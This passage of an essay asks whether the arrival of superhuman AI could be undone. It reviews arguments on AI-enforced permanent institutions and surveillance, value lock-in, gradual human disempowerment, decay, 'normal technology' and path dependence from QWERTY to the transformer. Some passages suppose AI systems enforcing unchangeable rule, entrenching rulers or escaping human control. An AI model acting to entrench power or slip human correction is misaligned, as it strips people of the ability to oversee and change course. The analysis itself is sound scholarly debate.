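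The institution also has to survive disasters and enemies. Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If the risk per century stayed the same for a million years, the chance of surviving would be 37 percent. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and the animals that eat them. Machines running on nuclear power would be much harder to wipe out.

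As for enemies, the authors assume that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic power and could then watch everybody. By their estimate, renting as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022, so a full-time AI guard for one person would have cost about $88,000 a year. They cite estimates that the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After two decades at those rates, the guard would cost between $1 and $2,400 a year. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough, as long as it prevented people from building weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power or escaping into space. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, because a centralised world might be vulnerable to a single devastating hack.

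Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and outside threats are solid, but they are less certain of the one about keeping AI loyal. They know of no credible objection to total stability but can't rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation willing to stagnate could avoid most causes of change. They think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, unless it meets aliens.

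They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it or that it would be possible as soon as AGI exists. They also don't argue that the long-run future depends heavily on what people do now. It might not, if almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change, or if most people would reach similar moral views after enough thought. Their paper makes a good case that a group with most of the world's economic and military power could use AI to make other things irreversible, but it doesn't show that the arrival of superhuman AI is itself irreversible.

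### MacAskill's mechanisms and his estimate

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill asks how likely this is. He avoids relying on the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody is able to leave. He is more worried about powerful people who could change society but never will. He looks for events that could easily have gone differently, and whose effects last for much of civilisation's lifetime and predictably make the future better or worse.

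An obvious objection is that very little in history has lasted like that. MacAskill replies that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval, just as a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins but the ball always settles in a slot. The analogy holds only if the causes of historical change eventually stop, and he gives several reasons to think they might.

Superhuman AI could give people more control over the future. Finnveden and colleagues describe how leaders could appoint an AI to enforce a constitution. Two rival countries could also have AI enforce a treaty between them. Rulers might be able to live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Other people could design their successors before they died, since most new minds will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody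 chooses. People might also learn to edit their own minds, so that a zealot could make himself incapable of doubting his religion.

Death may matter less than this suggests, at least for rulers. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, which would still threaten a ruler who did not age.

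The remaining mechanisms would reduce disruption. One is technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented every major technology. Bostrom's completion conjecture implies that people will get there eventually if research continues. After that, no new invention would upset the existing order as gunpowder and the printing press did. Power might also become so concentrated that no outside rival remained. Or defence might become much easier than attack, so many powers could coexist and each would keep what it started with. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space, where the first groups to settle distant star systems might hold them indefinitely.

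He expects these technologies to arrive close together because AGI would accelerate research. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of the paper, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. For example, suppose the future will be either wonderful, with a value of 100, or worthless, with a value of 0, and the two are equally likely today. The variance is then 2,500. If the century is equally likely to go well or badly, and the expected variance falls by a third, to about 1,667, a well-informed person in 2100 would put the chance of the wonderful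 future at 79 percent if the century had gone well and 21 percent if it had gone badly. That would make this an extraordinarily important century, but the future would still be far from fixed.

The estimate is MacAskill's judgement, not the output of a model. It depends on people wanting permanent control as well as having the means. As evidence that people want it, he lists ideological purges, including the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars in 1209, after which Catharism disappeared. He also cites Mary I of England, who burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, and Elizabeth I, who outlawed the Mass a few years later. These examples show that rulers often try to entrench their values, but Mary's case also shows how quickly a successor can reverse them.

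In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes that society is unusually malleable now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history tends to move from early flexibility to later rigidity.

The requirement that effects be predictable is also hard to meet. Immortal rulers might be worse than mortal ones because nobody could outlive them, or better because they would have to live with their mistakes. An event can greatly narrow the range of possible futures without anyone knowing whether it has made the future better.

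### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could entrench itself in stages, without starting out with technology that would keep it in power for a million years. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for ten years. During that time they find a way to stay for another twenty, and during those twenty they find a way to stay for another forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

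Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Let pₖ be the chance that the regime falls in its kth term, given that it has survived until then. The chance that it survives n terms is

Sₙ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose the regime's risk of falling is 10 percent in the first term and halves each term. Its chance of surviving forever is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on, or about 81 percent, and most of the risk comes in the first three terms. If the risk stays at 10 percent, the regime's chance of surviving is 35 percent after ten terms and 0.5 percent after fifty, and it is certain to fall eventually.

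A regime whose risk of falling shrinks each term has a chance of lasting forever only if the risks of all its terms add up to a finite number. Risks that start at 10 percent and halve each term add up to 0.2. But if the risk is 10 percent in the first term, 10/2 percent in the second, 10/3 percent in the third and so on, the sum 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.033 + … grows without limit. A regime facing those risks would have a 47 percent chance of surviving a thousand terms, but it would be certain to fall eventually.

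How long the regime lasts also depends on the length of its terms. In MacAskill's example, each term is twice as long as the last, so twenty terms last more than ten million years. Even with a constant 10 percent risk per term, the regime would have a 12 percent chance of lasting that long. If every term were ten years, it would have the same chance of lasting 200 years. Either period could make the regime irreversible for everyone now alive.

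The same arithmetic could help a society that wants to stay open to change. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will eventually enter one. A chance of 0.1 percent a year would make this almost certain within 10,000 years. But the chance could fall as the society got better at preventing lock-in. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved each period, the society would have an 81 percent chance of avoiding lock-in forever. They respond that a society in which every permanent state had become permanently unlikely would already have stabilised something. That seems right, though it would have stabilised its ability to change course.

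### Losing control without a turning point

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could also permanently lose influence over their societies even if nobody intended it and AI improved only in small steps.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems need human work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. A harmful ideology is also limited, because it can't spread once it has destroyed the communities that believe in it.

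If AI does the work, these constraints weaken. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, though it could still hold elections. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with countries that depend on oil revenue. People might be richer than before, which would make their loss of influence harder to notice. In the worst case, people would struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

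Each step would make sense to whoever took it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Students will avoid training for work they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer people able to do it if the AI fails.

Suppose a country's hospitals hand over diagnosis to AI. After one year, they could go back within weeks, because all their doctors would still remember how to diagnose patients. After ten years, the younger doctors would need retraining. After forty, hardly anyone still working would ever have diagnosed a patient unaided, and medical schools would have to rebuild the skill from books while patients waited. Under the definition of irreversibility given earlier, the set of actions B that could restore the original situation keeps shrinking, though no single year is the point of no return.

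A hospital system could avoid this by making its doctors practise without AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that whole societies would manage anything similar, because the institutions that might correct one another would be weakening at the same time. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. That solves an economic problem, but those people now depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer depends on taxing its citizens.

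Jedlička objects that accounts like this include only feedback that makes things worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any organised opposition, although new technologies have often provoked such opposition. He thinks the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. If he is right, societies may change course while they still can.

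In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues point out that tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. The example also supports the view that such influence can be reversed, because campaigners eventually won much of that fight. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 15 percent do now. But the campaigners won in a country where politicians needed votes and the government needed healthy workers, and an AI-run state might need neither. Opposition is therefore likely to work much better early in the process than late.

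People have never had much control over where humanity was going, so it is unclear how much they would lose. Nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or planned the Industrial Revolution. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this, because their argument is about limits on how bad things can get. They note that past societies, however cruel, relied on people and tended to collapse if they failed to support basic human needs. An economy run by AI might not rely on people, and so might continue even if it failed to support them.

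"Gradual Disempowerment" says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping humans from gradually losing influence to AI. That is a good reason to start looking for a plan, but it is weak evidence that none can be found. The paper bases its claim that the loss would be "effectively irreversible" on the direction of the incentives, without estimating how strong they are compared with the resistance they would meet.

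### Competition and decay

The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to doubt that any regime could last as long as Finnveden and colleagues suggest. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that organisms, firms, empires and software systems tend to decay with age, while whole industries and biospheres keep growing because new competitors replace the old. Whether a world government would decay depends on which group it resembles. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on the same blog, he adds that stronger governance lets a society function with less competition, so a society with bad goals could become dysfunctional faster.

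Error correction doesn't prevent this kind of decay. A perfect copy of an outdated constitution is still outdated, and laws and software accumulate exceptions and patches even if every bit is intact. Finnveden and colleagues would reply that a dominant institution could stop the world from changing, so its rules would never go out of date. It would also have no rival to exploit its decline, whereas the Aztec empire fell to invaders and their local allies.

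In the escape-velocity calculation, a small permanent risk matters more in the long run than a large risk at the start. If the risk of the regime falling halves each term as before, but decay keeps that risk from going below 1 percent, the regime's chance of surviving a hundred terms drops from 81 percent to 31 percent, and it can no longer last forever.

There may also be several powers instead of one. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would fight until natural selection determined which survived. MacAskill thinks strong defences or AI-enforced treaties could prevent this, but nobody knows whether defence will be stronger than attack in a world with superhuman AI. Castles and trenches each favoured defenders until someone invented a way past them.

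However, continued competition does not necessarily keep the future open. If the most productive and aggressive powers always won, an observer might be able to predict who would end up with most of the resources. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson complains that MacAskill uses "value lock-in" to cover different things. A ruler who forbids new values is different from a competition that keeps selecting the same ones, though both would reduce uncertainty about the long run.

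Even if Hanson is right about decay, the fall of an AI-run regime wouldn't restore the world that came before it. Spain lost Mexico in 1821, three centuries after Cortés, but the Aztec empire did not come back. Decay is a good argument against a constitution lasting a trillion years, but a much weaker argument that the arrival of superhuman AI could be undone.

### Whether there is one transition to undo

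The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to picture AI's arrival as a single momentous event. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that, like electricity or the internet, it is very important but slow to spread and open to human control. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, they argue that no level of capability will suddenly transform the world. A company that announced AGI would still have to turn it into useful products. Its customers would then have to retrain staff and reorganise their work, and legislators might have to change the law. With earlier technologies of this kind, the process took decades.

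Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do (capability) from what people allow it to do (power). An AI might be able to design a better medical trial than any researcher, but it can't run one on patients without permission. They therefore reject the idea of a critical point after which people can't stay in control. In a later guide to AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long chain of causes between a more capable model and its effects on society, with opportunities to intervene all along it. On this view, people would correct mistakes one at a time, as when a hospital stops using a bad diagnostic tool, and would never have to undo AI as a whole.

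Their critics dispute both the pace and the conclusion. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI will spread slowly or that human control will be enough if the AI's own goals are wrong. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but points out that this doesn't make AI similar to past technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* suggests the normal-technology view may allow for AI that, within a few decades, can replace people in much of what they do, which would make "normal" an odd word for it.

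Narayanan and Kapoor concede that self-improving AI could produce some abrupt effects, and they want early warning systems for it. They also say that their framework may eventually need revision, but that whatever comes after the changes they describe is too far off to prepare for. That makes their view a poor guide to whether AI will be irreversible over centuries, though it may still be a good guide to the next twenty years.

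The argument that AI will change society slowly answers fears of a sudden takeover, but not of gradual disempowerment, which would itself be slow. The disagreement there is about whether companies that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to, because human oversight is slow and expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite, because badly supervised AI makes costly mistakes, and they think regulation should strengthen the incentive to supervise it where necessary. They cite self-driving car companies, which have had strong business reasons to be careful. But companies are less likely to lose business over a slow loss of skill among doctors, or of influence among voters, because these are harder to notice than a crash and harder to blame on anyone.

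Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, expect rivals to catch up quickly, which makes permanent rule by one country look less likely. But if AI spreads that quickly, it is also harder to take back. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they note that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, and conclude that restricting access can gain only a little time. Once thousands of people have a copy of a model, no company or government can recall it. Running it on a large scale would still take chips and electricity, so governments could in principle shut down the data centres. The disruption would depend on how many hospitals, power grids and government offices relied on them.

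## The case that the path depends on choices

People have kept technologies before because they had built so much around them, as hospitals and power grids might with AI. Economists have studied this in cases such as keyboards and railway tracks, and some conclude that small accidents decided what millions of people later came to depend on. If that also happens with AI, its future may be much more open than the tech tree suggests.

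### The typewriter and its keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why the top row of an English keyboard spells QWERTYUIOP. The printer Christopher Sholes, who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867, began with the keys in alphabetical order. The metal bars that struck the paper jammed when a typist hit keys in quick succession, and he spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce jamming. Remington, an arms maker, took over manufacturing in 1873. Its mechanics moved the R into the top row so that salesmen could impress customers by quickly pecking out TYPE WRITER.

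At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs had no typebars to jam. Some had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. But when touch typing appeared late in that decade, its teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave more typists a reason to learn QWERTY. By 1905 the main makers of rival machines were offering QWERTY too.

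David identifies three conditions that locked in the QWERTY keyboard layout. Machines had to match typists' skills, each new user made the system cheaper for the next, and retraining a typist cost much more than rearranging a machine's keys. He calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when long-past events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome.

By David's count, Sholes was the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter, so few inventions have a better claim to be inevitable. Yet its keyboard could easily have been different. People who call AI inevitable mostly mean that someone will build it, while their critics mostly have in mind features that, like the keyboard, could turn out differently. Those features matter more for AI than the keyboard did for the typewriter, because they include who controls the AI and whether it does what those people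 want.

### How small leads grow

The economist Brian Arthur worked out the theory in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and nobody minds which side of the road to drive on. At first the drivers choose at random. Then one side gets ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and everyone else joins it for safety. An observer could be sure that all the drivers would end up on the same side without knowing which.

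Arthur's general point is about increasing returns, where a technology becomes more valuable to the next user as more people adopt it. Puffert's *Path Dependence* sets out a version of Arthur's model in which half of all buyers prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buyer gets a value of 10 from the preferred technology or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer of the one chosen. While sales are nearly level, everyone buys the technology they prefer. Once A leads by more than 20 buyers, even those who prefer B get more value from A, so nobody buys B again.

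Until then, each buyer moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. If A leads by d, its chance of winning is

(21 + d) / 42.

Technology A therefore starts with a 50 percent chance, and a lead of ten buyers raises it to 74 percent. Each buyer shifts that chance by about 2.4 percentage points until one technology locks in, which takes 441 buyers on average. After that, no single buyer can change the outcome.

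A Pólya urn shows a gentler kind of self-reinforcement. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Each ball drawn at random goes back in with another of the same colour. The share of red balls always settles eventually, but at the start every final share is equally likely, so the urn is as likely to end up about 90 percent red as about half red.

When the urn holds r red and b blue balls, the final share of red has an expected value of r / (r + b) and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of

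√( rb / ((r + b)² (r + b + 1)) ).

With one ball of each colour, the standard deviation of red's final share is √(1/12), or about 0.29. If ten draws leave 8 red and 4 blue, red's expected final share is 0.67 and the standard deviation falls to √(32/1,872), or about 0.13. The outcome is much less open, but blue still has an 11 percent chance of ending up in the majority.

Early draws affect the final share of red most because the urn holds few balls at that point. Adding one extra red ball at the start raises the expected final share from 50 to 67 percent, while adding it when the urn holds 500 of each colour raises the expected share by only 0.05 percentage points. On average, the first n draws remove n / (n + 2) of the initial variance in the final share, so the first draw removes a third, the first ten five-sixths, and the first hundred 98 percent.

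We can therefore be certain that a process will settle without having any idea where. For example, someone could correctly predict that the AI industry will converge on one dominant design without knowing which design it will be.

The political scientist Scott Page (2006) cautions in *Path Dependence* that this urn's future depends only on how many balls of each colour have come out, not on their order. Three reds followed by a blue leave the same urn as a blue followed by three reds. An early red matters more than a late one only because it makes later reds more likely.

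Page also shows that a small change in the rules can make the long-run outcome certain. If each drawn ball goes back with one of the opposite colour, every draw still depends on the earlier ones, but the share of red always returns to one half. If both colours reinforce themselves but one does so much more strongly, that colour always takes over. So increasing returns in an industry are not enough to show that its outcome was open. Barnett and colleagues could say that AI which replaces workers is like the colour with the stronger reinforcement.

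### Whether people stay on a worse path

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, argued that the winner may also be the worse technology. Puffert reproduces the payoffs from one of his examples, in which all buyers have the same tastes:

| Earlier buyers of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
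| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 31 |

The first buyer chooses A because its benefit is 10, compared with 4 for B. That makes A more attractive to the next buyer, so nobody ever buys B. Yet if a hundred people arrive in groups of ten, they get a total benefit of 1,450 from A, when they would have got 1,750 from B.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reply in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that anyone who owns B and knows these figures can make money by preventing the mistake. The owner could pay the first ten buyers 6 each and the next ten 3 each, at a cost of 90. The third ten would need no payment. After that, B is worth more than an A that nobody has bought, and the owner could charge the last seventy buyers up to 840 in total for the extra value. Lock-in to A therefore requires that nobody owns B, or that nobody with money knows how good B could become.

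Their historical example is the contest between the video formats Betamax and VHS. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS arrived in 1977. Buyers preferred VHS, whose tapes could record for longer, and within months it was outselling Betamax despite Betamax's early lead.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people took the worse path even though they knew of a better one and could feasibly have taken it. Liebowitz and Margolis think only the third would show that markets had failed, and they doubt it happens often.

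David had presented QWERTY as a case of third-degree path dependence. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard earned back the cost of retraining within ten days. Puffert writes that Liebowitz and Margolis showed that such claims rested on dubious experiments, and that they cited ergonomic studies putting Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. But he adds that they never answered David's account of how typing schools gave QWERTY its lead.

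Railways are a better example. Most engineers have favoured tracks wider than the standard 4 feet 8½ inches, but over half of the world's railway routes use that width. George Stephenson, who built some of the first modern railways, had worked with it on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it. Jedlička adds that the United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before its Civil War, and that the Union's victory helped Stephenson's spread faster. Railways would have been built without Stephenson, but probably with a different distance between the rails.

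Much of this dispute doesn't matter for superhuman AI, because Liebowitz and Margolis want to know whether markets waste money. Here the question is whether events could have gone differently, and in all three degrees of path dependence they could have. The degrees are more useful for deciding what to do. If nobody can yet know which path is bad, it makes sense to keep several open, whereas a path already known to be bad is a reason to change course.

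Liebowitz and Margolis's optimism also depends on people being able to reverse their choices. Their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* (1998) contrasts the economy with evolution. If turtles die out, they won't reappear when shells become useful again, but people who give up cars with big engines can always go back to them. Deploying an AI system that nobody could remove would be more like the extinction of the turtles. An owner who steers buyers towards the more profitable technology also has no reason to count the harm that technology does to everyone else.

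### Three decisions in AI's history

Existing tools and training can also favor some AI designs over others. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes the "hardware lottery", Hooker's term for how some research ideas win partly because they suit the chips and software available at the time. *Expert Assessment* (2025) notes that once one design dominates, industry standards, university courses and research priorities form around it.

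In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) look for "leverage nodes" in this history, meaning decisions where a small change had large effects. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, the entrepreneur Luke Drago proposes three: Google published the transformer, wealthy donors funded OpenAI, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argues that choices like these brought general intelligence decades closer, well before the technology was economically viable. These choices probably had quite different effects on the date, the form and the destination.

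The transformer is a design for neural networks that eight researchers, most of them at Google, published in 2017. Earlier language models mostly read a passage one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Nearly all large language models now use some version of the design. Drago says publishing it did not maximise Google's profits. OpenAI benefited, since it built its GPT models on the transformer.

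If Google had kept the transformer secret, others would still have had its main ingredient, a technique called attention that researchers had published in 2014, and many groups wanted faster language models. If others had a 30 percent chance each year of finding an equally good design, the median delay would have been about two years. At 10 percent, the rate used earlier for a popular idea, it would have been between six and seven years. In the meantime, Google might have built a long lead, or researchers might have settled on a different design that was easier or harder to understand and control. Secrecy could have changed the date and form of superhuman AI, but it is hard to see how it would have prevented it.

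OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and received roughly $130 million in donations. Drago says that people who expected no return donated a billion dollars, but that was the amount pledged. Even the smaller sum gave ambitious researchers a well-funded place to work outside Google. Without OpenAI, DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, would still have been trying to build AGI. The biggest difference might have been fewer rivals, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A world with one leading laboratory might have moved more slowly, and it would have given one company more power.

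The nonprofit's founding purpose also affected its later contracts. Fletcher and Khan describe an agreement under which Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, would have no claim on AGI. A laboratory with ordinary shareholders would have had no need for such a clause. Fletcher and Khan also describe leaked documents that defined AGI by a threshold of $100 billion in profits. They point out that such a threshold can reward companies for delaying announcing AGI or keeping their systems' abilities vague, even if the technology hasn't changed.

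ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was the easiest of the three to replace. OpenAI already sold access to similar models, and Google and Anthropic had unreleased chatbots. Someone would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year or two. But Drago says that most people at OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed, and that the investment boom followed from the decision to release it. Google rushed out a competitor within months. If the boom had started two years later, companies would have ordered fewer chips in the meantime, and the computing power that Barnett and colleagues treat as a precondition for new models would have arrived later.

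As evidence that these choices saved decades, Drago says that experts' estimates of the time left until AGI have shrunk tenfold since 2020. That shows the experts were surprised, but not what caused the progress. During those years they also learned how much language models improve when they get larger, and the models would have improved that way whoever built them. The delays from reversing the three decisions also might not simply add together, because other groups would have kept working during each delay. A total of five or ten years seems easier to defend than several decades.

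### Changing the order of inventions

Drago accepts that people can't build the internet before they have electricity, but he denies that this fixes the order of everything else. For example, nobody has to invent better tools for attacking computers before better tools for defending them, because neither depends on the other.

Drago's historical evidence includes Mesoamerica, where people put wheels on clay figures but did not build carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull them. Drago objects that people can push a wheelbarrow themselves, and that the Incas of South America had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The Maya built paved causeways, one over sixty miles long, but had no wheeled vehicles to use on them. He concludes that societies either choose what to develop or sometimes fail to develop the best technology, and that neither possibility fits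 a fixed order of invention.

The Maya example is a good reply to the claim that every society finds the same solutions. It is less helpful for AI, because no neighbour of the Maya had carts, whereas a government that declines to develop AI today can see other countries developing it.

Renewable energy is a better precedent, since governments changed its course on purpose while fossil fuels were still cheaper. Solar panels have become about 20 percent cheaper each time their cumulative production has doubled. In a simplified case, suppose solar power starts at four times the price of coal power and all its costs fall at that rate. After production has grown by a factor of x, its price relative to coal is

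4 × x^(−0.32),

which reaches 1 when x is about 74. Hardly any private buyers would pay extra for that long, but governments subsidised solar power for decades. It is now often the cheaper choice, and people buy it without caring about the climate. Drago puts renewables at close to half of the world's electricity. That is nearer to their share of generating capacity, and their share of the electricity actually produced is about a third.

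Barnett and colleagues could reply that this is the easy case, because a solar panel and a coal plant produce the same electricity. Drago answers that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, and people had to make one. If he is right, we can't tell whether a technology is irreplaceable just by looking at the alternatives that exist today. Arthur's work suggests that this kind of change is difficult, since once a technology has locked in, ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to displace it. Solar power needed much more than a small subsidy, and it still hasn't displaced fossil fuels.

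Drago wants to apply the same approach to AI. "Differential technological development" means deliberately changing the order in which technologies arrive, usually by speeding up those that protect people relative to those that endanger them. As an invented example, suppose a tool for designing viruses will arrive in ten years and a good defence in fifteen, and each year in between carries a 4 percent risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 18 percent. Delaying both by five years doesn't change the total, but bringing the defence forward to year eleven cuts it to 4 percent.

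### AI that assists against AI that replaces

Drago's equivalent of solar power is AI that helps people do their work. Barnett and colleagues say such tools will lose to AI that does the work alone, as in their example of robots cleaning rooms. Drago thinks the tools could stay competitive for a long time, perhaps indefinitely. He argues that people threatened by automation will pay for anything that keeps them employable, and that companies can improve their products faster in a market with many individual customers than in one with a few large employers.

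He also thinks the order of events matters, because ordinary people can support a market for such tools only while they still have wages to spend. If too many lose their jobs first, the tools may never become good enough to compete. As in Arthur's model, whichever kind of AI gets far enough ahead could make the other unprofitable.

But Liebowitz and Margolis's objection counts against Drago here. AI that replaces workers resembles technology B in the table, since it starts out less useful but may become far more valuable as it improves. Investors who expect this can fund years of losses in the hope of large profits later. To keep assistive tools ahead, Drago would need either governments willing to subsidise them for as long as they subsidised solar power, or evidence that the investors are wrong.

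Drago pointed out in 2025 that assistive tools were already useful while autonomous agents kept failing. That advantage has shrunk now that some systems can work alone on tasks that take a person many hours. He also emphasised that very few researchers can advance the frontier, citing one who reportedly turned down a billion dollars from Meta before accepting more. Their choices matter, though less as AI takes over more of the research. Like Barnett and colleagues, Drago has a commercial interest in the question, in his case because his company, Workshop Labs, is building AI systems that each serve one person.

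The line between assisting and replacing may also shift without anyone deciding to move it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's model to people who hand work over to AI. The benefit to each user is

quality / effort + r × n,

where n is the number of users and r is what each gains from one more person working the same way. Quality falls as n rises, because errors go unnoticed and people lose the skill to catch them. Suppose that effort is 1, r is 0.05, and quality falls from 10 to 7 as the number of users grows from none to a hundred. The benefit to each user still rises, from 10 to 12. Everyone has a reason to continue although the work is getting worse, and a person who has stopped checking the results is no longer being assisted in any useful sense.

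One of Drago's proposals is to aim for a different outcome by building many narrow systems, each superhuman in one field, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Like the weaker AI considered earlier, these might provide enough of the benefits of a single general system to make building one less attractive. But a company that wanted one system to coordinate all the others would still have a reason to make that system general.

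### When a different date means a different outcome

A determinist can accept nearly all of this and say that such choices only change the date. Page makes the argument precise by separating two ways history can matter. It can affect what happens in a given year or where things end up in the long run. His example is the American idea of "manifest destiny", that settlers were bound to spread across the continent. The gold found near Sutter's Mill in California helped decide which regions filled up first, but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California without it.

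*Water Above the Ocean* responds that how an outcome comes about can matter even when the outcome is inevitable. The essay argues that Britain was always going to lose its larger colonies because governing them from so far away cost too much. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. Saying only that all these countries became independent leaves out most of what their citizens care about.

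Page's Ergodic Theorem gives conditions under which the determinist is right. The system must have a limited number of possible states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and some route from every state to every other. In the long run, the chance that such a system is in any given state is the same wherever it started.

For example, suppose the country that leads in AI is either a democracy or a dictatorship, and has a 10 percent chance each decade of changing from one to the other. If it starts as a democracy, it has a 90 percent chance of being one after ten years, 66 percent after fifty, and about 51 percent after two hundred. If it starts as a dictatorship, it has about a 49 percent chance of being a democracy after two hundred years, so the starting point is almost irrelevant by then.

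Now suppose that superhuman AI allows whichever government is in power to stay there permanently. If it arrives after ten years, the country that started as a democracy has a 90 percent chance of remaining one forever. If it arrives after fifty, the chance is 66 percent. The technology is the same and equally certain to arrive in both cases, but the later date lowers the chance of permanent democracy. For a country that started as a dictatorship, the later date would raise that chance from 10 percent to 34 percent.

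Timing matters in this example because something irreversible happens while other conditions are still changing. Timing also matters when a delay affects some things more than others, as with the virus and its defence. If companies took five more years to build superhuman AI, legislators could use all of that time, but safety researchers would make less than five years' worth of progress if their work depended on studying the newest models. If every relevant kind of progress stopped for the same five years, the delay would achieve very little and would still postpone new medicines.

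## The objection that treating the future as fixed removes choices

People seldom look for alternatives to something they think is bound to happen. A government that believes superhuman AI is inevitable may never ask its officials how to stop it, even if it could be stopped. Critics therefore object to calling superhuman AI inevitable, as well as to the evidence for that claim. They accuse believers of bad logic, dodging blame and serving the companies that build AI. Some of these accusations are much stronger than others.

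### The sick man and the doctor

The logical complaint is more than two thousand years old. The Stoics believed that fate determines everything, and their critics replied that, if so, nobody need do anything. Cicero reports their reasoning, which philosophers call the idle argument, in *de Fato*. Suppose you are ill. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero remarks that anyone who followed this argument would do nothing all his life. He adds that the argument works equally well without fate, if "you will recover" has always been either true or false.

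The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that some events are fated only together with others, and he called these events "confatal". Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with his wife, and Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you may be equally fated to call the doctor.

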